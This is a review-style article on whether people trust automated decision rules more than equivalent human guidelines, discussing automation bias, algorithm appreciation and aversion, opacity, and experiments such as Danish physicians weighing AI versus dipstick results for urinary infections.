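# Trust in automated decision rules compared with equivalent human guidelines, and the role of opacity

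## What is compared, and how trust is measured

Hospitals, courts, banks and employers use rules to sort people. Some of these rules are guidelines, which are written for people to read, interpret and apply. Others are automated decision rules, which software applies to data to produce a score, a rank or a recommendation. Programmers write some automated rules by hand, and computers learn others from past cases. A guideline and an automated rule can have the same content, but many suspect that people defer more to the automated one because software works at scale, looks objective and gives no reasons. Few studies test this hypothesis directly, and several of those contradict it. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, and some of the hardest cases come from triage, the sorting of patients by urgency or expected benefit when staff cannot treat everyone at once.

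### One rule in two forms

A simple triage rule for an emergency department might give a patient one point for breathing 22 or more times a minute, one for low blood pressure and one for confusion. Anyone with two points sees a doctor next. In one hospital, the rule is on a card and a nurse counts the points. In another, software takes the same three items from the patient's record and shows the score on a screen.

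The card and the software have the same content, but they differ in other ways, most of which have little to do with how people feel about machines. The nurse usually looks at the patient before turning to the card, but the software's score may already be on the screen when she arrives, before she has formed her own view. The defaults also differ. The card gives nobody a place in the queue until she uses it, whereas the software's order stands unless she makes an override, a human decision that departs from the rule's output. The card also shows its reasons, so a nurse who thinks a patient seems confused only because he is deaf can leave that point off. If the screen shows only a "2", she has to guess which items produced it.

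The card and the software also differ in who is responsible for a mistake. If a nurse adds up the points on the card wrongly, the error is her own. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that responsibility for a mistake made with software is spread across developers, hospitals and users. A clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. So if staff follow the software more often than the card, greater trust in machines is only one of several explanations.

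### Opacity and perceived objectivity

Opacity is the user's inability to see why a rule gave its output. It comes in three kinds, and they need different remedies:

- **Secrecy.** A company sells a hospital a score that predicts which patients will deteriorate, and keeps the formula as a trade secret. Publishing the formula would solve the problem.
- **Complexity.** A journal prints a formula in full, with thirty weighted terms. Anyone may read it, but nobody at a bedside can follow how it ranked this patient above that one.
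- **Reasons that nobody can recover.** A neural network learns to read X-rays from a large set of examples. Its developers can inspect every number inside it and still be unable to state why it called one image abnormal.

Software that generates an explanation after the fact does not fully solve this last problem. Such explanations are approximations, as Sánchez notes, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

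A paper guideline can also be somewhat opaque, for example if a card lists a cut-off of 22 breaths a minute but not the source of that number.

Perceived objectivity is the belief that a source is free of personal interest, mood and prejudice. Opacity could reinforce this belief, because a nurse who cannot see the reasons for a score cannot find fault with them. But she could just as well distrust the score because she cannot inspect it, so experiments are needed to find out whether opacity raises or lowers trust.

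### Trust, reliance and institutional deference

Trust here means a person's stated belief that a source is competent and dependable, which researchers measure with questionnaires. Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the source's advice, whatever they say they believe, and researchers measure it by recording those decisions. Institutional deference is an organisation's practice of letting a rule's output stand, through policy, default or pressure on staff. Questionnaires and laboratory tasks do not detect it.

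Different measures of trust can disagree. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received correct advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. They rated the AI advice higher in quality, but the label had no strong effect on their confidence in their diagnoses. A nursing commentary, *Deciding with the machine*, describes a ward nurse who dismisses her third sepsis alert of the night by reflex after weeks of false alarms, and a novice who delays reporting a patient's decline because the system flagged nothing. A questionnaire about trust might not predict either action. Records of decisions can also mislead. If a hospital demands a written justification for every override of an automated score, staff may think poorly of the score and still follow it nearly always, and a log of their decisions would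 look like confidence.

When the advice is a number, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person's first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and the final estimate is 120. The person has moved 20 out of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The measure is undefined if the advice equals the first estimate. It also requires a first estimate made before the advice arrives, so it cannot be used for the nurse who already has the score on her screen.

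We also can't tell from a weight of 0.5 whether the person did well. Moving halfway to 140 is an improvement if the truth is 140, but if the truth is 95 it may be over-reliance, which means following wrong advice when the person could have noticed it was wrong.

Medical studies often count the times clinicians switch answers after consulting a system, because diagnoses are not numbers on a scale. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis that includes a systematic review, regards the "negative consultation" as the clearest measure. In a negative consultation, a clinician has the right answer, consults the system and changes to a wrong one. This happened in 6% to 11% of cases in four studies. Counting all wrong decisions after wrong advice would exaggerate the problem, since some clinicians would have made the same mistake unaided. A system can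 cause some errors and still greatly improve accuracy overall. In one of the four studies, clinicians switched from right to wrong in 7% of cases, but the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%.

### Automation bias, from cockpits to clinics

Automation bias is over-reliance on the output of an automated system. It produces commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system gave no advice or alert.

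The idea of automation bias grew out of aviation research in the 1990s. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka were already using the term by 1996, when they and their colleagues wrote about decision aids in aircraft and other high-technology settings in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. *Automation bias*, their study of airline pilots with colleagues, describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning a shortcut that spares them from checking.

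Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a commission error. Pilots were flying simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco when the alert system announced an engine fire that did not exist. They had been told beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but almost all of them shut down an engine anyway. They may have doubted themselves as much as they trusted the computer, because a pilot who feels behind events may suspect himself before the hardware. The pattern also varies a lot between studies. Goddard cites a 1997 aviation experiment with 55% omission errors and no commission errors.

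The experiment in *Automation* tested whether an automated aid causes omission errors or people are just careless. People faced the same events on the same tasks, with and without the aid. Having the aid caused the omission errors, but the aid also modestly improved performance on every event where it did not fail.

In *Automation bias*, the standard reference in medicine, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) screened 13,821 papers from several fields and kept 74. They concluded that decision support mostly improves performance but introduces new errors, and that trust, confidence, experience, workload and time pressure affect how often those errors occur.

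For her thesis, Goddard also pooled the four healthcare studies whose methods were most alike. People made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%) when a computer had given wrong advice, and in 172 of 407 cases (42%) in the control groups. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). In three of the studies, doctors read heart tracings with or without a computer's interpretation, so the control group had no advice. The fourth study comes closer to comparing a computer with an equivalent human source. Nurses checked infusion orders for mistakes, and they let the error stand in 38 of 72 computer-generated orders and 29 of 72 handwritten ones. This difference could be due to chance (ratio 1.31, interval 0.92 to 1.87), and typed orders also differ from handwritten ones in legibility.

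It is less certain how far such results apply to professionals doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work.

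### Effort and attention

The effort account is one of two main explanations for why people accept wrong output. It holds that agreeing saves them the work of checking. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for more information or think hard about what they already have.

On the attention account, people monitor a system less when it is nearly always right, so their attention is elsewhere when it fails. Researchers call this complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises evidence that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when nobody has explained the aid's behaviour, so opacity may play a role. Heavy workload should also make complacency worse on this account, but the evidence is mixed. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*,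 found both omission and commission errors, but neither harder tasks nor interruptions changed how often they occurred.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effort account directly. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control where the errors fell. Each worker checked ten tables, and the analysis used the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure. A random half of the workers had to type in the right figure when they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.

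The extra work had the predicted effect, but it was small. Workers who had to type a correction made fewer corrections. They left more wrong figures unchanged, but they also changed fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. Accuracy did not differ once the researchers adjusted for other factors, so the extra work changed the kinds of mistakes workers made more than the number.

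Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more, though this is a correlation, since researchers can't assign attitudes at random. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a six-item survey about AI and automation, and those with a favourable view let more errors stand and were less accurate. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers nor showing three right or three wrong figures at the start made a difference. Difficulty also seems to have mattered a lot. Workers caught 82% of simple errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions.

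In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite this experiment as evidence of automation bias. They mention the effort and attitude effects, but not that accuracy was unchanged. They also write that early interactions strongly shape how people use a system later, but Beck and colleagues did not find this, at least over ten tables.

The origin of the effort hypothesis seems most relevant to the card and the screen. Beck and colleagues took it from survey research, where staff who check codes already assigned to people's answers tend to leave them unchanged. This tendency doesn't require a machine, and a nurse in a hurry may accept a colleague's tally for the same reason.

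### Why wrong machine advice is not enough

Older research found that people deferred too little to formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl, in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians' forecasts with simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did as well or better in all but one. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even formulas that give every item equal weight, like the three-point triage rule, tend to predict better than experts. Many clinicians still preferred their own judgement, and one objection Dawes discussed was that deciding about people by numbers is dehumanising. But the formulas Meehl's clinicians resisted were ones that anyone could work out with a pencil. The clinicians were comparing rules with personal judgement, so their resistance doesn't settle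 whether people trust a rule more on a card or on a screen.

Experiments with wrong machine advice, including the one in which radiologists saw false mammogram ratings, also can't show whether people defer more to machines than to humans unless another group gets the same advice from a human. In Goddard's pooled figures, 54% of decisions were wrong after wrong computer advice, compared with 42% in the control groups, so the wrong advice added roughly 12 points. The effect of the computer as a source depends on the share of decisions that would be wrong if a human colleague gave the same advice. If that share were also 54%, people would be over-relying on advice, and its coming from a machine would add nothing. If it were 48%, half of the 12-point increase would be due to the machine. If it were 60%, people would defer more to colleagues than to computers.

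Researchers therefore need matched comparisons, which hold the content or accuracy of the advice fixed and change only its stated source. Jennifer Logg and colleagues did this with numerical estimates. Results so far are mixed. Goddard cites a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people were initially more inclined to trust an automated aid than a human one. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice whether it seemed to come from an AI or a person, and they showed neither aversion to algorithms nor a preference for them. Sánchez takes a result of this kind to mean that over-reliance reflects how clinicians generally handle advice under uncertainty.

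A matched comparison that changes only the label, though, leaves out the timing, the defaults and the hospital's policy on overrides, which may account for most of the difference between the screen and the card in practice. It is a good test of perceived objectivity but a poor one of institutional deference, which has to be studied in rules that are in use.

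## The same advice labelled as human or algorithmic

When people know nothing about a source except its label, they often give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found this in a series of matched comparisons. In the first, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. It was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier experiment, so the researchers could truthfully credit it either to those people or to an algorithm that had run calculations on people's guesses. Participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people.

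The gap was about the same on other tasks:

| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, human label | Weight of advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict the chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how much one person would like another as a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess the weight again, with university participants | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

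Logg and colleagues showed the dating experiment to 119 academics, whom they recruited largely through the mailing list of a society for research on decision making. On average, the academics expected people to give the human advice 14 points more weight than the algorithmic advice, but people actually gave the algorithmic advice about 12 points more weight.

These results don't amount to over-reliance. The advice on the photograph was nearly perfect, so people who followed it more closely made better guesses, and participants moved no more than halfway towards it on average. They couldn't see how the algorithm worked, which evidently didn't stop them from relying on it. But there was no comparison group that could see its workings, so the experiments can't show whether opacity made people rely on it more.

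The human source in the last row of the table was arguably weak, because the label was "another participant" and a stranger's single guess deserves less weight than a calculation. This objection doesn't apply to the first three rows, where the human label referred to a group of people. Logg and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they told 671 people that the human advice came from one person picked at random out of 314, and that the algorithm's advice drew on all 314. People moved 24% of the way towards the single person's advice and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. They should have moved about 50% towards the person's and close to 100% towards the algorithm's, so they underused both, and underused the algorithm more.

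### Own judgement and expertise

The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 403 people estimated where a US state ranked for airline passengers, with a bonus that depended on accuracy. Before seeing any data, they chose whose estimate would count. Of those choosing between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves. Both groups were equally confident in the model, but people were more confident in themselves than in another participant. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms may therefore be ordinary overconfidence. The instructions also called the model "sophisticated" and credited it to "thoughtful analysts", which probably made people more likely to choose it.

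Logg and colleagues gave 301 online workers and 70 US national security professionals the photograph and three forecasting questions, such as whether Britain would trigger its departure from the EU by July 2017. The online workers again gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic, while the professionals heavily discounted advice from either source. This made the professionals less accurate than the online workers when the advice was labelled as algorithmic, but the two groups were about equally accurate when it was labelled as human.

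The professional sample was small, and the accuracy results depended on three events, one of which the advice got badly wrong. But if the pattern is general, it matters for hospitals, because nurses and doctors are more like the professionals than like people guessing weights online. The professionals trusted themselves and showed no particular aversion to algorithms, since the label made little difference.

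### What happens after a mistake

The best-known evidence for the opposite view is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer and predicted how well past students had done from eight facts about each, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answers. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third did both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

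The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies, but it still made mistakes. People who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Loyalty to their own forecasts doesn't fully explain this, because in one study the human alternative was another participant.

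Both findings can hold because Logg's participants had never seen the algorithm's results, while Dietvorst's finding concerns people who had seen it make errors. Dietvorst's control groups hadn't seen its results either, and, as Logg and colleagues point out, they preferred the model or were indifferent. The experiment in which 66% chose the model over themselves used materials from one of those control groups. Later authors have often cited the 2015 paper more broadly, as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

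Dietvorst's result may be the more relevant one for hospital staff, who use the same score hundreds of times, but that depends on which of its errors they see. A nurse learns within the hour that an alarm was false, but may never learn that a patient the score ranked fifth should have been first. If Dietvorst and colleagues are right, staff should gradually lose confidence in alarms, but could stay confident in rankings for a long time whether or not the rankings are accurate.

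Neither paper compares the card with the screen, though. Dietvorst and colleagues use "algorithm" for any evidence-based formula or decision rule, which would include a triage card. Many of Logg's participants understood the word similarly. When asked to define it, 42% described mathematics or an equation and 26% a step-by-step procedure, and few of these definitions would require a computer. Like Meehl's clinicians, the participants were weighing a rule against human judgement.

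### An algorithm against a human expert

A stronger human source seems to remove the algorithm's advantage. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked Dutch participants to act as members of a school board. The board had three teachers on trial contracts and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from the personnel department and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and half that consultants had. All participants read that the scores were 95% accurate.

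The researchers made the two sources conflict. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. Automation bias would show up as more people dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm. It didn't appear in any of the three studies:

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
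|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, February 2020 | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Citizens, March 2020 | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The difference among the civil servants favours the human experts and is too large to be due to chance. But the study took place a month after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of algorithms in government. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and could be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore read the overall difference as a reaction to the scandal, not as a settled distrust of algorithms.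 The result resembles Dietvorst's, except that these people had learned of the algorithm's failure from the news.

The studies are a weak test of automation bias because most participants ignored the score, whoever had produced it, and relied on the written evaluation. That left little room for the label to make a difference. Even with both citizen samples combined, the researchers could probably have detected a rise of about five percentage points in the share of participants following the score, but not a rise of two points. Following the score also wasn't clearly a mistake, since participants had read that it was 95% accurate. The studies are therefore good evidence against a large effect of the label when a written human assessment contradicts the score. They are weaker evidence about settings such as a busy ward where staff only have time to read the score.

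### Beliefs about who is better at the task

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, offer an explanation for why the direction of the effect varies. They gave each online worker 32 examples of one of four tasks: dating paintings to a period, recognising American cities from photographs, spotting sarcasm in online posts, or guessing from census data whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. Workers answered on a sliding scale and could change each answer after seeing advice, which was the average answer of about 50 earlier workers. Everyone read that the source of the advice was 80% accurate, and only the wording and a small icon differed, presenting that source as either people or an AI.

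Workers also said whether they thought an AI or the average person would do better. Most favoured the AI for paintings (67%), cities (62%) and incomes (66%), while 80% favoured people for sarcasm. They likewise changed their answers more often after AI advice on the first three tasks, and more often after human advice on sarcasm. Among those who changed their answers, the label made no detectable difference to how much they changed them.

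Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people take advice in two steps. They first decide whether to use it, and then how much to change their answer. The source matters at the first step but hardly at the second, and the researchers report a similar pattern among dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a lesion. An average weight of advice does not separate the two steps. An average of 0.45 could mean that everyone moved a little less than halfway toward the advice, or that 45% of people adopted it fully and the rest ignored it.

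The label also affected accuracy on the paintings. Advice labelled as AI raised accuracy by 11.8 points, while the same advice labelled as human raised it by only 7.1 because fewer people used it. On sarcasm, accuracy rose by 3.3 points under either label. If this account is right, people defer to whichever source they think is better at the job, and for many jobs that involve data they now think the machine is better.

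### Perceived objectivity as the cause

Objectivity here can refer to how people see the task or how they see the source of the advice. A task seems objective when it appears to have a right answer that anyone could check.

Castelo and colleagues (2019) are usually cited for the first idea. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, summarise the research on it: people consider algorithms more reliable for objective tasks but think subjective ones need a human quality, so they trust algorithms less to detect humour or plan a wedding. The sarcasm result fits this well. Logg's experiments fit it less well, because she and her colleagues chose the song and dating tasks to be progressively more subjective, yet the algorithm's advantage hardly shrank. Beliefs about competence could also explain most of the pattern. Detecting sarcasm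 and identifying the city in a photograph both have right answers, but people doubt that a machine can detect sarcasm.

Mok and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested something close to the second idea, which is nearer to the suspicion about hospital software. They showed 179 online workers ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the person would repay. Some workers read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others that a statistical model had. After each prediction, the workers learned whether the applicant had actually repaid. Four of the ten predictions were wrong, and all four marked a reliable borrower as a bad risk. For some workers, all four mistakes were about women, while for the rest, two were about women and two about men.

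People rated the model as less fair than the analyst, by about a third of a standard deviation, and also as less accurate and less suitable for a real bank. If they saw machines as impartial, they should have rated it as fairer. Before the first mistake, ratings of the two were about the same, so the model didn't start with a reputation for fairness and then lose it. Ratings of the model fell further than ratings of the analyst after a first mistake that was part of a pattern against women. When the mistake wasn't part of such a pattern, the difference could be due to chance.

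Mok and colleagues suggest that people may expect human assessors to make biased mistakes. If so, people do hold machines to a higher standard of neutrality, and judge them more harshly once they fail to meet it. This explanation is speculative, and the finer comparisons are uncertain because the four groups had only about 45 people each. The workers only gave ratings, so the experiment measured trust and not reliance.

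At the end of the same experiment, workers said they understood the model's predictions less well than the analyst's, although both groups had seen the same facts and predictions, with no reasons given for either. The word "model" alone made the reasoning seem more obscure. Trust was also lower for the model, which fits poorly with the opacity hypothesis that unexplained reasoning makes people more deferential.

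Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reasoned that a score from a seemingly neutral algorithm might make people feel free to act on their prejudices. For some participants in the second study, they changed the lowest-scoring teacher's surname to El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score and decided against the teacher when the name was Moroccan, compared with 8.6% when it was Dutch.

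The algorithm didn't widen the ethnic gap. With the algorithm's score, the share rose from 10.6% for the Dutch name to 11.6% for the Moroccan one, and with the consultants' score it rose from 6.2% to 12.9%. The difference between these two increases runs against the prediction, but it could be due to chance. The evidence for an overall ethnic effect is also weak, because it passes the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. The civil servants showed the opposite pattern, following the score against 5.0% of the teachers with the Moroccan name and 8.3% of those with a Dutch one. The researchers think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, but accept that some may have given the answer they thought was expected.

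### Conversations with AI assistants

Most of these experiments presented the advice as a bare number or score. People now often get advice by talking to a chatbot, and recent studies of these conversations find a larger advantage for the machine. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer hard questions about physics, probability and logic, then discuss five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the AI advisers to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

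People learned to distrust the bad advisers only if someone told them the right answer after each conversation. With that feedback, they went along with a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they went along with the wrong assistant 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Trust began high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, rather than building up gradually with good advice. This pattern also reconciles Dietvorst's results with Logg's.

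In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to another person instead of an AI. The AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. But the comparison wasn't matched, because each adviser made its own arguments, and a language model may argue better than a volunteer with five minutes to type. A good record also helped the AI more than the humans. Jones and colleagues compared advisers who had always been right with advisers who had been right half the time, so this result could equally mean that mistakes hurt the AI more.

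*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) shows that people can prefer one source of advice without relying on it more. Participants rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice (5.0 against 3.5) and better in quality (3.7 against 2.6). Yet they were no more confident in their decisions after one than after the other, and neither kind of advice changed what they did when money was at stake.

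### What the meta-analyses add

MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis in which Lu and his co-authors pooled 163 studies comparing people's preferences for AI and for humans, partly to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 papers. They explain the mixed findings by arguing that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the decision needs to consider them as individuals. Otherwise, people prefer the human. The first condition is close to what Vodrahalli and colleagues found. The second may be important in medicine, where patients can feel that their case is unusual.

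By contrast, according to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, another meta-analysis finds a strong "human superiority effect" when people must decide whether to follow advice rather than merely evaluate it. The results depend heavily on which studies the analysts pool, since a consumer's request for advice has little in common with an estimate of a stranger's weight. The newer work makes a general preference in either direction look less likely. For a triage score, it suggests asking whether the nurses think software judges urgency better than a colleague does, and whether they have seen it misjudge a patient.

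## Doctors given equal information from AI and from familiar sources

Doctors seem to give an AI's output less weight than an equally accurate test they already know, but about as much weight as a colleague's advice. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) showed 372 primary care physicians in Denmark equally accurate results, telling some that they came from an AI and others that they came from a urine dipstick. Those told the results came from an AI changed their estimates 41% less than the others. This discussion paper has not been peer reviewed.

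### A dipstick and an AI of equal accuracy

The doctors had to judge whether women aged 22 to 35 had a urinary tract infection. A laboratory can find out by trying to grow bacteria from a urine sample, but this takes two to four days. In the meantime, doctors rely on symptoms and on the dipstick, a paper strip that reacts to signs of white blood cells in the urine. Antibiotics work if bacteria are the cause, but many other conditions produce the same symptoms, and unnecessary prescriptions add to antibiotic resistance.

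Each doctor read six short descriptions of patients, estimated each patient's probability of having an infection, and said whether they would prescribe an antibiotic. They then saw a result, randomly positive or negative, and answered both questions again. For 193 doctors, this was a dipstick result. The other 179 read that it came from an AI tool that predicted the laboratory's finding from the patient's medical history and current dipstick result, and were told to assume the tool had clinical approval. Both groups read that the result had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, meaning that it is positive for 80% of patients who have an infection and negative for 60% of those who don't.

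The dipstick moved the doctors' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, compared with about 11 for the AI. When Huang and colleagues asked beforehand, the doctors put the dipstick's sensitivity at about 76% and its specificity at about 50%, both lower than the figures they then received, so an inflated opinion of the dipstick doesn't explain the difference.

Overlapping information probably explains little of why the doctors changed their estimates less after the AI's result than after the other, equally accurate one. The AI drew on the patient's history, some of which the doctors had already used in their first estimate, so a smaller change might have been reasonable. But the descriptions contained hardly any history beyond age and diabetes, and the doctors made no allowance for overlap later, when the researchers told them outright that two sources overlapped.

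A bigger limitation is that the experiment compared the AI with a dipstick rather than a guideline. A dipstick is a physical test of the patient's own urine that doctors have used since their training, whereas the AI was new to them and hypothetical. The experiment therefore tests the effect of familiarity as much as the effect of getting information from a machine. Comparing the AI with a printed scoring sheet that combined the same facts would be closer to comparing the triage card with the screen, but the experiment did not include such a sheet.

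The patients were also imaginary, so no mistake could hurt anyone. Huang and colleagues reply that this applied equally to both groups, and that doctors who prescribed more in the survey tended to work in clinics that prescribe more to similar patients in practice. Still, the fear of harming a real patient could discourage doctors more from using an unfamiliar tool than from using a familiar one.

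### How far the result should have moved them

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a doctor should reach after a test result. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). For a negative one, it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

The published figures for this dipstick test are a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 58%. If a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of infection, a positive result raises the probability to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.42), or 66%, and a negative result lowers it to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.58), or 25%. The experiment used the rounder figures of 80% and 60%, which give likelihood ratios of 2 and 1/3 and probabilities of 67% and 25%. The doctor's estimate should therefore rise by 17 percentage points after a positive result and fall by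 25 after a negative one. The negative result is more informative, and Danish doctors learn this as a rule of thumb that the test is good for ruling infections out.

Huang and colleagues estimated how strongly each group responded compared with Bayes' rule. The doctors supplied their own starting probabilities, so the 50% is only an illustration, but for a patient at 50% the estimates work out as follows:

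| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Doctors shown the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Doctors shown the AI | 65% | 35% |
| Doctors shown the AI, leaving out those who largely ignored it | 71% | 30% |

The doctors revised their estimates by close to what Bayes' rule prescribes when the result came from the dipstick, and they correctly gave a negative result more weight than a positive one. When the result came from the AI, they revised almost enough after a positive result but much too little after a negative one. Even the doctors who used the AI treated its two results as equally informative, raising their estimates by 21 points after a positive result and lowering them by 20 after a negative one.

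Both groups were given the same sensitivity and specificity, so stating a tool's accuracy was evidently not enough. Huang and colleagues think the doctors had a rule of thumb for reading the dipstick but none for reading the AI. They reject the alternative explanation that the doctors were being cautious and deliberately discounted an unfamiliar tool when its result was reassuring. Caution should have made the doctors respond less to the negative result than to the positive one, but they responded about equally to both. This isn't decisive, because the doctors might otherwise have responded more to the negative result, and caution could have reduced that response to about the same size as the other.

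Whatever its cause, doctors' distrust of the AI harmed some prescribing decisions. Doctors who had planned to prescribe an antibiotic dropped the prescription 40% of the time after a negative dipstick, and were 15 percentage points less likely to drop it after a negative AI result. Across all patients with a negative result, doctors prescribed antibiotics to 14% after the dipstick and about 18% after the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. There was no clear difference after positive results.

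### The doctors who ignored the AI

The average combines two different responses to the AI. Of the doctors shown the AI result, 34% changed their estimates by less than three points for at least four of the six patients, compared with 7% of those shown the dipstick result. The other two-thirds responded to a positive AI result as strongly as doctors in the dipstick group responded to a positive dipstick. As in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments, the source mainly affected whether people used the information at all.

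The doctors explained in their own words what they had considered. Those who mentioned the AI's accuracy, or the fact that it used more data than they had, were more likely to have used it. Those who expressed general distrust, or complained that they couldn't see how the tool worked, were less likely to have used it. One wrote, "I don't trust AI yet". Complaints about opacity were therefore associated with less reliance, the opposite of what the suspicion about hospital software predicts. But this is a correlation, and the doctors wrote their comments after seeing the patients, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

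None of the doctors mentioned liability. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Danish law, under which patients receive compensation without anyone blaming an individual doctor, and malpractice suits are almost unknown. In a country where doctors fear being sued, liability could increase or decrease their reliance on AI.

The doctors who ignored the AI would be hard to identify in advance. They were similar to the others in age, sex, experience with generative AI and prescribing quality. Huang and colleagues checked 25 characteristics and found two that were clearly linked to ignoring the AI. Doctors who ignored it more often worked in clinics that relied on telephone consultations and made little use of microscopes. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such link.

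None of the doctors received feedback on the AI's predictions, so their response to it might change with use. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence from a study of lung scans by Goldsmith-Pinkham and others, in which radiologists rejected an AI's information less often as they gained feedback, but still rejected it sometimes. Experience can also make people less willing to use a model, as it did for Dietvorst's participants after they saw its errors.

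### Counting one result twice

In the second part of the experiment, the doctors saw three more patients, this time with both an AI result and a dipstick result. The two results always agreed. About half the doctors read that the AI's prediction already took the dipstick result into account, and the rest read that it did not.

This should have made a difference. Suppose the AI is as accurate as before and the dipstick has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50%, so that a positive dipstick has a likelihood ratio of 1.4. If the two tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 2.8, and two positive results raise the patient's probability of disease from 50% to 74%. If the AI has already made full use of the dipstick result, the dipstick adds nothing and the probability stays at 67%.

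The doctors changed their estimates by about 21 points in both cases. If they had followed Bayes' rule, those who knew of the overlap would have changed theirs by about 7 points less than the others. They almost certainly noticed the overlap, because a reminder appeared beneath every dipstick result. More than three-quarters of the doctors nevertheless said it was important to see the dipstick separately.

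The double counting also affected treatment. For patients with the same mild symptoms, doctors prescribed an antibiotic 8% of the time after seeing only a positive AI result, and about twice as often when they also saw a positive dipstick result that the AI had already used. This comparison is based on only 130 decisions by 80 doctors.

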